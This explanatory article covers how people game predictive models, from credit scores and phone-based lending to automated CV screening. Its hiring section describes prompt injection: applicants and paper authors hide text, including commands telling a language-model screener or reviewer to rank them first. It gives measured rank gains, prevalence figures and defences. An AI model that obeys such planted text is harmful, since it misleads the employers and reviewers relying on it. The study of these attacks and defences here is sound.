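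When a designer makes a yes-or-no decision by acting only on predictions above some threshold, a tiny change in the model can shift the data abruptly, and there may be no stable model, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out. Suppose a bank blocks a type of payment whenever its model predicts that the payments are mostly fraudulent. Fraudsters stop using that type, the next data show no fraud, and the retrained model lets the payments through. The fraudsters then return, and the predicted fraud rate alternates between 0 and 1 indefinitely as the bank keeps retraining.

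### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

A proxy can also fail when nobody is gaming it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the law to more than gaming and distinguishes four ways that relying on a proxy weakens its link to the goal. An earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates each with basketball and height.

The *regressional* effect comes from random error. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to a shorter star, because choosing by height also selects tall people with little skill. Suppose a proxy score equals quality plus an unrelated error, and quality and error follow bell curves with the same spread. People who score 2 points above average are then, on average, only 1 point above average in quality. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is usually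 mild, since the highest scorer is still the best choice. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that among the top scorers, higher scores go with lower quality if huge errors are common enough compared with huge differences in quality.

The *extremal* effect occurs when the proxy reaches values where its usual correlation with the goal no longer holds. Height usually helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play.

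In the *causal* effect, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a person who wants to be taller might notice that good basketball players are tall and start practising, which would improve their basketball without making them taller.

Gaming is a form of the *adversarial* effect, which needs a second party with different aims, such as an aspiring professional who lies about their height.

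The regressional, extremal and causal effects occur even if nobody is gaming the model. A lender encounters the regressional effect whenever it picks the highest scorers, the extremal effect when it lends to people with scores outside its past experience, and the causal effect if it raises customers' credit limits because customers with high limits tend to repay. Retraining on new outcomes can correct all three, because the errors don't change in response to the correction. With the adversarial effect, people learn from the corrected model what to change next.

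### When retraining is enough

Hardt recently showed that retraining can settle no matter how strongly predictions raise outcomes, if the designer adds a penalty for large predictions. In the video example with the factor of 1.2, a suitable penalty halves every retrained prediction, so each one is 5 plus 0.6 times the last, and the predictions settle at 12.5. A better video that starts from 20 minutes instead of 10 settles at 25. Each prediction is half the real watch time, but together they rank the videos correctly. That is enough for a site that only needs a ranking, but a lender that sets interest rates needs the actual chance of default.

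The videos are sure to stay in the right order only if the feedback is equally strong for all of them. Suppose a third video starts from 8 minutes, but its owner is good at turning prominence into views, so its factor is 1.5. With the same penalty, it settles at 16 minutes, above the better video's 12.5. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences in gaming ability, which Frankel and Kartik blame for the loss of information. Retraining also can't distinguish quality from a false signal that doesn't depend on the model's predictions, such as a fixed number of fake views.

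Retraining is safer when some of the data comes from people who don't respond to the model. Lee and Zrnic showed that the feedback shrinks in proportion to the share of such data. With a 40% share, the factor of 1.2 falls to 0.72 and retraining settles on a stable model. But this data can drift too, and their bound on the extra loss grows with the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining keeps up with slow changes but can fall far behind fast ones.

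Delay makes this worse. A lender may need years to find out who defaults, while applicants can learn about a new cutoff in weeks. If each retraining in the original video example used data one round older, the predictions would go 0, 0, 10, 10, 15, 15 and take twice as long to approach 20. The lender with the creeping cutoff fares worse because it keeps making bad loans for all of its 20 years.

A lender sees whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it rejected would have. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, proved that retraining on accepted applicants alone can end as far from the right model as the range of possible models allows, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model. In their example, everybody would repay, and a feature has one value for 90% of applicants and another for 10%. If the lender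 saw every outcome, it would give the feature no weight and accept everyone. But a lender that starts out favouring the 10% sees only that group repay, so retraining gives the feature as much weight as possible and the other 90% never get a loan.

For the same reason, a lender that sets its cutoff too high because it overestimates gaming will never discover the mistake in its own records.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a repair that estimates a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying and trains the model against the worst case in that range. They tested it in a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Of the methods compared, it came closest to the model that retraining would produce if every outcome were visible, whereas reusing data from earlier rounds barely helped. To set the range, the lender must know how quickly the chance of repayment changes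 between similar applicants, which it can't learn from accepted applicants alone. It could find out by accepting a few applicants at random, but some of those loans would go bad. The main simulation also assumed that people with the same credit profile always have the same chance of repaying. Gaming breaks that assumption, so the result is stronger evidence for ordinary lending than for lending to applicants who game the model.

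Even with complete and timely data, retraining may settle on a poor model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when the feedback is weak and the loss is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that without such conditions, a stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, and it gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst model available. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that the result can also depend on where retraining starts. If the lender had started with a cutoff of 0.8 and changed it only when another cutoff looked better in its records, it would have stayed at 0.8 and made half as many mistakes as at 0.7.

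Frankel and Kartik propose giving the gamed score less weight than a fit to the data would. In their example, the best weight is 0.6, below the stable weight of 0.7. If skill at gaming is again unrelated to quality, the naive weight of 1 gives an average squared error that is 87% of the error without the score. The stable weight lowers this to 30%, and the best weight lowers it to 27%. Retraining to the stable weight therefore achieves most of the possible gain in this case.

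*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) models the burden on users when people and several institutions keep adapting to each other. Over the long run in this model, imperfect decision rules led people to change more than they needed to. Better detection of gaming reduced the problem, as did telling rejected people what they could change to be accepted.

Frankel and Kartik's remedy is as hard to stick to as a random rule, because the designer has to keep ignoring its own data. Once it sets the weight to 0.6, people game less, and the weight that best fits the new data is about 0.75. A company with little competition, such as a dominant search engine, might keep the lower weight anyway. But a bank that gives credit data less weight than the records justify will lose out to competitors that use the data fully, so Frankel and Kartik expect competitive markets to end up at the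 stable weight unless a government intervenes.

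## Credit scores and lending models

A credit score predicts how likely someone is to fall behind on their debts. Lenders in the United States calculate it from credit reports, which cover about nine in ten adults. Banks and card companies update these reports every month. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes a scoring model that Federal Reserve staff built to resemble commercial ones. The staff started with 312 summary measures, such as the age of a person's oldest account and the number of serious delinquencies. They kept those that best predicted whether any of a borrower's accounts would go 90 days or more past due over the next 18 months. The FICO score, which American lenders use most, draws on the same kind of information and runs from 300 to 850.

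Some of the measures lenders use are very hard to game. To build a ten-year record of prompt payments, a borrower has to find the money for every payment for ten years. But a borrower can change other measures within a few weeks.

### Card balances and extra payment data

Scoring models treat a balance close to the card's limit as a warning, because people in financial trouble tend to run up their cards. Most card companies report the balance once a month, usually when they prepare the statement. Suppose somebody spends $1,800 a month on a card with a $2,000 limit and always pays in full. If they pay after the statement arrives, their credit report shows 90% of the limit in use. If they pay $1,600 the day before the company prepares the statement, the report shows 10% and their score will probably rise.

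This is gaming, since the borrower's finances are the same either way. But for somebody who always pays in full, the lower figure better reflects how much debt they carry. The trick is more misleading when a borrower who is short of money pays down the card with a loan from a relative, because that loan won't appear on any credit report.

Borrowers can legally raise their credit scores by paying down a card before its balance is reported. Many scores use only the latest balance, so the gain disappears when the card company next reports a high one. Newer versions, such as FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, use about two years of monthly balances. To game these, a borrower would have to keep the reported balance low for much longer, which is difficult for anyone in real financial trouble.

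Borrowers can also add information missing from their credit reports. Experian Boost, a service from the credit bureau Experian, lets them connect a bank account and have their phone, utility and streaming payments added to their Experian file. This can raise the score of a reliable person who has never borrowed much. Adding the payments isn't deceptive, because they are real, but it doesn't make borrowers more reliable, because they were already paying those bills.

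The weakness is that the service adds on-time payments and leaves out missed ones. Someone who paid all twelve of last year's phone bills and someone who paid only eight can both gain from joining, although the second person's missed bills are a reason for caution. A lender that uses another bureau's report won't see the extra payments.

### Renting a place on a stranger's card

An authorized user can spend on another person's credit card without being liable for the debt. The card's whole history, including the years before the user was added, usually appears on the user's credit report. Around 2007, companies began selling authorized-user status to strangers, a practice known as piggybacking. The buyer pays a fee, part of which goes to the cardholder, but doesn't receive the card or its number. This is plainly gaming, because it changes the buyer's credit report without changing their ability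 to repay.

Avery and colleagues simulated the effect of adding an old, well-paid account to people's credit reports. Someone who started near the 5th percentile of scores gained about 10 percentile points, and people with few accounts or short histories stood to gain the most. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that one company selling such accounts charged between $325 and $4,000 for each, and it called the company's advertised gains of 100 to 120 points unsupported (Orrick, 2020). Another firm, Personal Tradelines, claimed that a good account added an average of 15 to 45 points (Colorado Attorney General, 2025).

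Scoring firms can't simply ignore authorized users, because of a federal regulation meant to protect married women. In the 1970s, many of these women couldn't get credit because lenders had reported couples' accounts only in the husband's name. The regulation has since required lenders to consider accounts on which the applicant is a spouse's authorized user. But credit reports generally don't show which authorized users are spouses, so a lender may have to count them all.

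FICO responded by giving authorized-user accounts less weight, and the version of VantageScore that Avery and colleagues examined left them out. When the researchers rebuilt the Federal Reserve model without these accounts, most scores barely changed, but the model became slightly less accurate. Over a third of people with a score had at least one such account, usually for ordinary family reasons, and those people tended to manage their own accounts well.

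More recent evidence suggests that giving authorized-user accounts full weight is too much. Money (2026) reported on a study in which economists from Rice and the University of Wisconsin–Madison examined 16 years of credit records. Young adults on a relative's card had scores about 30 points higher than others their age and found it easier to get car loans and mortgages. They were then 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind than people who had started with the same score without this help. For those whose relative's card had a long history, the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points. Few of these families used a broker, but paying a broker to be added to a card produces the same kind of error in the score.

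Regulators have mostly pursued the sellers. In one case, according to Orrick, the FTC said it had never determined that piggybacking was legal. The FTC announced that the settlement barred the company from adding authorized users who don't get actual access to the account. In December 2025, Personal Tradelines agreed to stop serving Colorado consumers and pay $20,000, according to the Colorado Attorney General, which equals the fees for five accounts at the highest price in the FTC case.

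### Paying people to game a phone-based score

In Kenya, many people borrow through apps that score them on how they use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, cite a news report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a day. They wanted to know whether a model designed to anticipate gaming, as the theory of strategic classification recommends, would still work on real people.

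Researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so the app instead paid people according to predictions of their income, intelligence and other characteristics.

The first stage measured how hard each behaviour was to change. In some weeks people received a fixed payment whatever they did, which showed their normal behaviour. In other weeks the app offered a reward for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent in the evening. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the study, explains that participants also heard about effective ways to change their phone use, so that they would respond more like borrowers who had had time to learn these methods.

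The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by d units costs a person ½cd², so every extra text is a little more trouble than the last. Somebody who earns β for each unit will continue until the next one is no longer worth it. If they would normally do x units, they now do

x* = x + β/c.

Because the experiment set β, c could be estimated from the recorded change in behaviour. For outgoing texts c was 0.035, which means a reward of one cent per text would produce about 29 extra texts a week. For outgoing calls it was 0.48, so the same reward per call would produce about two extra calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

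An ordinary model's weights are fitted to people's normal behaviour, x. The adjusted model's weights are fitted to x + β/c, the behaviour expected once people know the weights. The adjusted model still loses some accuracy because some people send many more extra texts than others.

To predict income, the ordinary model added 0.63 cents to the payment for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.40 cents for each outgoing text. The adjusted model still added 0.54 cents for each outgoing call but subtracted only 0.11 cents for each outgoing text. It also subtracted 0.12 cents for each text in the evening, because evening texts were somewhat harder to change.

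In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people it guessed were high earners or had some other characteristic. The formula was secret in half of the conditions. In the others, people received a plain-language explanation of it and a calculator showing what different behaviour would earn. The table shows the typical error in the payments, averaged across characteristics.

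| Model | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted for gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

*Errors are root mean squared errors, from Björkegren and colleagues.*

Disclosing the ordinary model increased its error by 23%. When the adjusted model was disclosed, its error was only 9.3% higher than the ordinary model's when secret, and 11% lower than the ordinary model's when disclosed. People who knew only what the app was trying to guess often changed the wrong things. Those who wanted to look like high earners tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the reverse of what the formula rewarded, although this result was too noisy to be sure of.

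This experiment is better evidence than a simulation because real people had money at stake and tried to beat the model. But phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income, and the typical error under disclosure was larger than the average payment. The adjusted model's advantage was statistically clear across all the characteristics together, but not for income alone. A borrower who wants a large loan also has more to gain than these participants, and more than a week to prepare.

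A lender would need its own estimates of c, and experiments on customers are expensive. The researchers asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. Their guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs, yet in simulations a model built on the guesses predicted income better than the ordinary model and intelligence about equally well. Lenders also tend to see each applicant only once. In an appendix to the study, published in August 2026, one observation per person gave nearly the same cost estimates on average, though single samples varied a good deal.

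### Lenders and the 620 cutoff

Lenders can game a credit model too, if someone else relies on it. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders sold many of their mortgages to firms that bundled them and sold investors shares in the payments, a process called securitization. Investors could see a borrower's credit score but not what a loan officer might learn in conversation, such as that the borrower's employer was about to close.

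*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) studied subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with weaker credit, around a FICO score of 620. A market rule of thumb made loans just above 620 easier to sell than loans just below it. Borrowers at 619 and 621 are almost equally risky on paper, but among loans that required little proof of income, those just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below. A doubling in the volume of securitized loans was associated with about 20% more defaults.

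Keys and colleagues' explanation is that lenders checked less carefully when they expected to pass the loan on. The lender is the strategic user, and the investors' cutoff is the decision rule. If the lender stops looking for problems that the score misses, the same score comes to represent a worse loan, even though the lender hasn't raised anybody's score.

Bubb and Kaufman (2011) disputed this reading. In the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two largest buyers of American mortgages, released research showing that borrowers with scores below 620 accounted for about half of defaults, according to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*. The two companies then put score cutoffs into their guidelines to tell lenders which applications to examine more closely. If lenders examined a borrower at 619 more carefully than one at 621, they would turn away more of the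 bad risks at 619. Loans just below the cutoff would then default less often than those just above it, even if lenders kept every loan they made.

The two explanations differ on what should happen to sales at 620. If easier selling caused the careless screening, the share of loans sold should jump there as well. Bubb and Kaufman found that defaults jumped but the share sold did not in their main sample of loans that met Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's standards. Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had wrongly pooled loans sold to the two companies with loans sold to private investors, and that the 620 rule of thumb applied only to loans with little documentation. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig used data on both sold and retained loans and again found an effect on screening among subprime loans with little documentation. Bubb and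 Kaufman maintained their objection in *Securitization and moral hazard* (2014).

Both sides accept that lenders screened borrowers differently above and below a credit score of 620. The jump in defaults is therefore good evidence that a published cutoff changes how carefully lenders screen, but weak evidence that securitization made lenders careless across the whole mortgage market. The evidence that securitization was the cause is stronger for loans with little documentation, where a lender's own checks mattered most.

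Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, reached a related conclusion without relying on the cutoff. They studied securitized subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006. As securitization grew, the interest rates on new loans depended more and more on the facts lenders reported to investors. A default model fitted to early loans predicted too few defaults among later ones. The errors were worst where unreported information was most valuable, as with borrowers who had low scores or supplied few documents.

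A made-up example shows how this can happen even when every score correctly reflects the applicant's records. Suppose 100 applicants have the same score, and a careful loan officer refuses the 20 who seem least secure. Half of those 20 would have defaulted, and 4 of the remaining 80 do, so the lender records a default rate of 5%. When the lender stops checking and accepts everybody, 14 of the 100 default. The model still predicts 5% because its inputs haven't changed.

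Retraining on the new loans would correct the prediction, but only after the defaults had happened. Securitization can't be the whole explanation, since default models have also failed when private investors bought hardly any mortgages.

### Explaining a refusal

American law requires a lender that refuses an application to give specific reasons. European data-protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. This information helps applicants correct mistakes and become better borrowers, but it can also show them which factors to game.

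There is good evidence that some disclosure leads to improvement. For *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman ran a field experiment with more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers and told some of them that they could look up their FICO score. These borrowers raised their scores by making fewer late payments, which is what lenders want. However, the messages didn't include the scoring formula, so the experiment can't show what full disclosure would do.

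How an applicant responds to a refusal depends a lot on the reason. Someone refused for missed payments can do little except start paying on time. Someone refused for "limited credit experience", another standard reason, has more options. They can build a record slowly, pay to become an authorized user on a stranger's card, or take out a credit-builder loan, which usually holds back the money until the borrower has made all the payments. Burke, Jamison and colleagues, in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, randomly encouraged people to take such loans and found no effect on their scores on average. Many fell behind on debts they already had because they couldn't afford the extra payment, so an honest attempt to fix the stated problem can leave a borrower worse off.

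The Kenyan results roughly indicate how much a lender loses by explaining its decisions. Participants saw the complete formula, whereas a refusal notice gives only a few reasons, so applicants should usually be able to game the model less precisely from a notice. The lender can reduce its losses further by putting less weight on whatever applicants can easily buy or fake. A lender that does this loses much less from having to give reasons than the 23% loss for the ordinary model suggests.

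This matters more as lenders turn to data from outside credit reports. More than a billion people can't get loans or credit cards because they have no traditional score, according to InnovationMap, and lenders have begun to use phone and utility payments instead. Researchers at Rice University have found that grocery receipts can help such people get credit, and have since studied scores based on wider spending patterns. But a shopping pattern that predicts repayment when people don't know they're being scored may stop predicting it once they know their groceries affect their chance of a loan.

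In the Kenyan study, the average charge of a person's phone battery was among the best predictors of income or intelligence. A lender that chose its data by accuracy alone would have used it, even though people could easily change it.

Savings are harder to classify. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania that Björkegren and colleagues cite, people gave the hope of a larger digital loan as one of their top five reasons for keeping savings in a mobile-money account. A borrower who keeps the savings can draw on them when a payment is due, while one who withdraws them as soon as the loan arrives has only gamed the score. The balance available to the lender's model is the same in both cases on the day of the loan decision.

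## Automated hiring

Job applicants decide what their CVs will show when an employer checks them, just as phone-loan applicants decide what their savings balance will show. *ResumeShield* (2026) describes this as a structural weakness of automated screening, since applicants supply the text that the software uses to judge them. Roughly 90% of employers use AI to filter or rank CVs, according to a World Economic Forum figure in The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes applicants are trying to trick it* (2025).

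### From upload to interview

Screening usually starts with a parser, which extracts the text from the uploaded file and sorts it into fields such as skills, education and past jobs. The parser works on the characters stored in the file, which may differ from what a person sees on the page. Applicants control the layout, the wording and anything else the file contains.

Software then compares the CV with the job advertisement. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) gives the rule that older systems follow. If J is the set of required keywords in the advertisement and C is the set of terms in the CV, the applicant goes through when

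|C ∩ J| ≥ κ,

where κ is the number of matches the employer demands. Suppose an advertisement contains eight keywords and κ is 6. An applicant who has all eight skills but describes three of them in other words gets 5 matches and fails. Changing one phrase would be enough to pass.

Newer systems turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They score the match between a CV's embedding c and an advertisement's embedding j as

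similarity = (c · j) / (‖c‖ ‖j‖),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026) gives the example of "installation of public lighting networks" and "street lighting maintenance". A keyword filter treats these as unrelated, but an embedding can place them close together. Applicants can still raise their similarity by emphasizing whatever the advertisement emphasizes.

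Next, a language model may score the remaining CVs, rank them or summarize them for a recruiter. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) draws on interviews with several companies that use language models in hiring. Its test pipeline uses an embedding model to find suitable CVs and a language model to summarize them. A recruiter may read only the summary. At this step, tone and self-praise can matter as well as keywords.

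Applicants who get further may face a recorded interview or an online test. They can rehearse, ask a chatbot for answers or get somebody else to sit the test. Some employers let applicants choose between an AI interviewer and a human one. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a study of what that choice reveals. If stronger applicants tend to prefer one kind of interviewer, the employer can learn something about applicants from their choice, until they realize this and choose whichever makes them look better.

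Finally, a person reviews the shortlist and can ask questions that expose an invented skill. But the reviewer meets only the applicants the software let through. The employer never finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done, just as a lender never finds out whether rejected borrowers would have repaid.

### Matching the advertisement's wording

Rewording a CV to match an advertisement is gaming, but if the applicant has the skill, the new wording makes the keyword count a more accurate measure of their skills. Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025), a piece of careers advice, calls this communication rather than gaming. It also reports that adding keywords can raise an applicant's rank, sometimes by ten places or more, though a higher rank may not lead to a job.

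Wording still matters when language models screen resumes. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote several versions of each invented candidate's resume, varying the wording, structure and polish but not the evidence of competence. Of the models they tested, Llama-3.1-8B was the best at identifying stronger candidates, yet the changes in presentation reversed 29.6% of its choices between two candidates. They reversed 41.4% of Mistral-7B's choices. Both models are small, and larger ones may be less sensitive to presentation.

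### Text that only the software reads

Some applicants hide text in their applications, for instance by making it the same colour as the page, so that a parser will extract it but a person won't notice it. The text may be a list of keywords or a command to the language model. Security researchers call such text *prompt injection*.

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real CVs from hireEZ, a recruiting software company. A detector picked out tiny or nearly invisible text, and a language model then judged whether somebody had hidden it on purpose. This process flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1%. In over 90% of these, the hidden text contained only professional content, most often lists of skills, and no command.

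Applicants were hiding keywords in their CVs before employers had language models to screen them. In the larger of the two CV collections, the share of CVs with hidden text was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The paper's abstract mentions only the rise. In the other collection, the number of such CVs kept growing because people sent more applications. Zhang and colleagues consider 1% a lower bound because the detector may miss some hidden text, but their manual checks suggest that about 14% of its flags were false alarms.

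Companies' own figures vary more. The Independent reported that the staffing firm ManpowerGroup found hidden text in roughly 10% of the CVs it scanned with a new AI system, though the share of all its CVs was probably in the single digits. Greenhouse, a hiring platform, put the figure at 1%. The hireEZ estimate is the most informative because the researchers published their method and checked a sample by hand.

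Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the hidden text helped anyone. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured the effect with invented CVs for an IT support job. A model ranked ten applicants, then ranked them again after one added either a sentence of general praise or a command to rank that applicant first. All ten had five years of experience in one version of the experiment, and half had ten years in the other.

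| Model | Added line | Places gained, all equally experienced | Places gained by a less experienced applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Command | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Command | 2.4 | 2.6 |

*Average gains in a pool of ten when one applicant adds the line, from Baxi and colleagues.*

These gains can be close to the maximum. If five less experienced applicants filled the bottom half of the ranking, their average place would be eighth, so a gain of 6.5 places would take them to first or second. With DeepSeek and a direct command, weaker applicants must have overtaken stronger ones most of the time, though Baxi and colleagues say this happened "occasionally".

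The advantage disappears when every applicant adds the line. With DeepSeek and equally experienced applicants, it almost never helped once about 80% of them used it. Far fewer real applicants try this. In the hireEZ data, roughly one CV in a thousand contained a hidden command, so most employers would see at most one in a small pool, and a command works best when only one applicant uses it. But real systems may be harder to influence than this experiment suggests. Zhang and colleagues suspect that commands often get lost when a parser sorts the CV into fields, which would explain why applicants prefer keywords.

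*ResumeShield* proposes keeping the applicant's text separate from the employer's instructions, so that the model treats it only as material to judge. That should help against commands but not against hidden keywords, which aren't commands. Searching the file for text that a person can't see works against both. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of running such a detector on all of their nearly 200,000 CVs at about $20. A second method, which compares the extracted text with images of the pages and raises fewer false alarms, would cost about $2,680.

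Scientists have tried the same trick on AI reviewers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv contained hidden instructions, and *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 such manuscripts. According to *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026), the manuscripts came from at least 14 institutions in eight countries. Follow-up studies cited in *When AI reviews science* (2026) found that hidden instructions could raise a model's review scores and change how submissions ranked.

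One defence of the hidden lines was that they were traps for reviewers who used AI improperly. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts* rejects this because the lines consistently served their authors' interests. Someone setting a trap could have asked for a harmless odd word instead of a good review. The temptation to hide such lines may grow as conferences openly adopt AI reviews. AAAI 2026, a large AI conference, added one AI-written review to the two human reviews each paper received in the first round.

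### Models that favour their own writing

An applicant can also benefit from AI without hiding anything. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether language models favour CVs they wrote themselves. The researchers took 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI writing tools were common, removed the summary at the top of each, and had various models write a new one from the rest of the CV. They then gave each model the human summary and its own summary of the same person, in random order, and had it pick the stronger.

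If p is the probability that a model picks its own summary, its self-preference is

p − (1 − p),

which is 0 for an impartial judge and 1 for a model that always picks its own. A model might simply write better summaries, so Xu and colleagues adjusted for measurable features such as length, tone and vocabulary. After this adjustment, self-preference in the five larger models ranged from 67% to 82%. GPT-4o had the highest figure, which means that it would choose its own summary over an equally good human one about 91 times in 100.

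Statistical adjustment can miss differences in quality, so Xu and colleagues also asked people to compare some of the pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B tended to choose their own summaries even when people thought the human-written one was better. The preference was weaker but still present when the model had only polished a human summary.

Xu and colleagues tested how this would affect shortlists by having these three models choose four CVs from pools of ten. Each pool contained five people's CVs twice, once with a human summary and once with the model's own. Depending on the occupation, CVs with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. Both versions of a CV listed the same experience, but real applicants differ in experience, which should make the style of a summary matter less.

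Knowing which model the employer uses may not help an applicant much. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of the other two models, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. Applicants who write without AI are probably at the greatest disadvantage.

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. In the first, they instructed the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the second, they took a majority vote among the original model and two much smaller ones that showed little self-preference.

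| Judge | Original self-preference | With instruction | With majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

*Self-preference over human-written summaries after adjusting for quality, from Xu and colleagues.*

The vote may be less effective than it looks. Replacing the two small models with coin flips would have halved the self-preference, because the original model's vote would then decide the outcome only when the two flips differed. An employer would need to check that the small models can tell a good summary from a bad one.

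In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) propose that the employer run every CV through its own language model and consider the rewritten version alongside the original. Applicants without access to a good model then get some of the same help as those who have it. They proved that, as the number of rewrites grows, the outcome stops depending on which group had better access to AI. The employer would still have to make sure its model didn't add false claims to an honest CV.

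### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Employers used to learn something about applicants from cover letters written for a particular job, because writing one took effort that was more worthwhile for people who were likely to do the job well. Economists call this a costly signal. Language models have removed most of the effort.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the effect on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs by naming a price and writing a brief proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model gave all the earlier proposals and a sample of the later ones 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine questions. Five questions, which counted double, asked how well the proposal fitted the job, for instance whether the writer had clearly read the details. The other four covered skills, experience,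 English and tone. A proposal almost identical to another by the same person scored zero on the five questions about fit. The researchers converted the total to a scale from 0 to 18.

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the average proposal score was 5.16. Workers who spent longer on a proposal got higher scores, although the average time was a minute and a half. Among workers who were hired, a higher score predicted a five-star result. Employers seemed to know this, since a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67, when the average bid was about $149.

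By the spring of 2024, the average score had risen to 7.50, and proposals written with the platform's own AI tool averaged 11.88. The same improvement was now worth a price cut of only $14.85, and scores no longer reliably predicted a five-star result. Scores varied more than before, but the differences were less informative about the worker.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) used 5.8 million applications on the same platform to study the April 2023 launch of that AI tool. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. After the launch, the link between tailoring and a callback (a private conversation with the employer) weakened by 52%. The link also weakened for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters were written with it, so tailoring a letter by hand became less useful for getting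 a callback.

Editing still carried some information, since workers who spent longer revising an AI draft were more likely to get an offer. However, Galdin and Silbert found that AI-written proposals that workers spent longer on had lower tailoring scores. Employers may have noticed something in the edited letters that neither study's measure of tailoring captures.

To estimate who lost, Galdin and Silbert modelled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated it without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to need higher pay, so they struggled once they could compete only on price. Average wages fell by 5%, but employers gained very slightly because cheaper labour made up for weaker hires. They would therefore have little reason to pay for a better signal of ability.

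The simulation removes the signal completely, whereas real employers still gave it some weight in 2024. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion in the five months after the tool's launch, a result they call preliminary. Who gets the work can change even when these totals hold steady, so this result doesn't contradict the simulation. Still, the 19% figure is better read as the effect of losing the signal completely than as a measurement of what has already happened.

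### How employers respond

Employers on Freelancer.com came to rely more on work history, which is hard to fake with AI. Cui and colleagues found that the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which is based on past jobs and reviews, grew by 22%. At the same time, more applications came from newcomers, who have no work history on the platform. In Galdin and Silbert's data, people who had never won a job there sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards.

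Limits on applications give people a reason not to waste them. When the AI tool launched, Freelancer.com allowed 6 bids a month for free, 50 for $4.99 and 100 for $8.95. Even with limits of this kind, the average coding job attracted 63 applications after ChatGPT's release, up from 29 before it. A stricter limit would reduce the number of applications, but it would most hurt honest beginners who need many attempts to win a first job. A limit that people can pay to raise also favours those with money.

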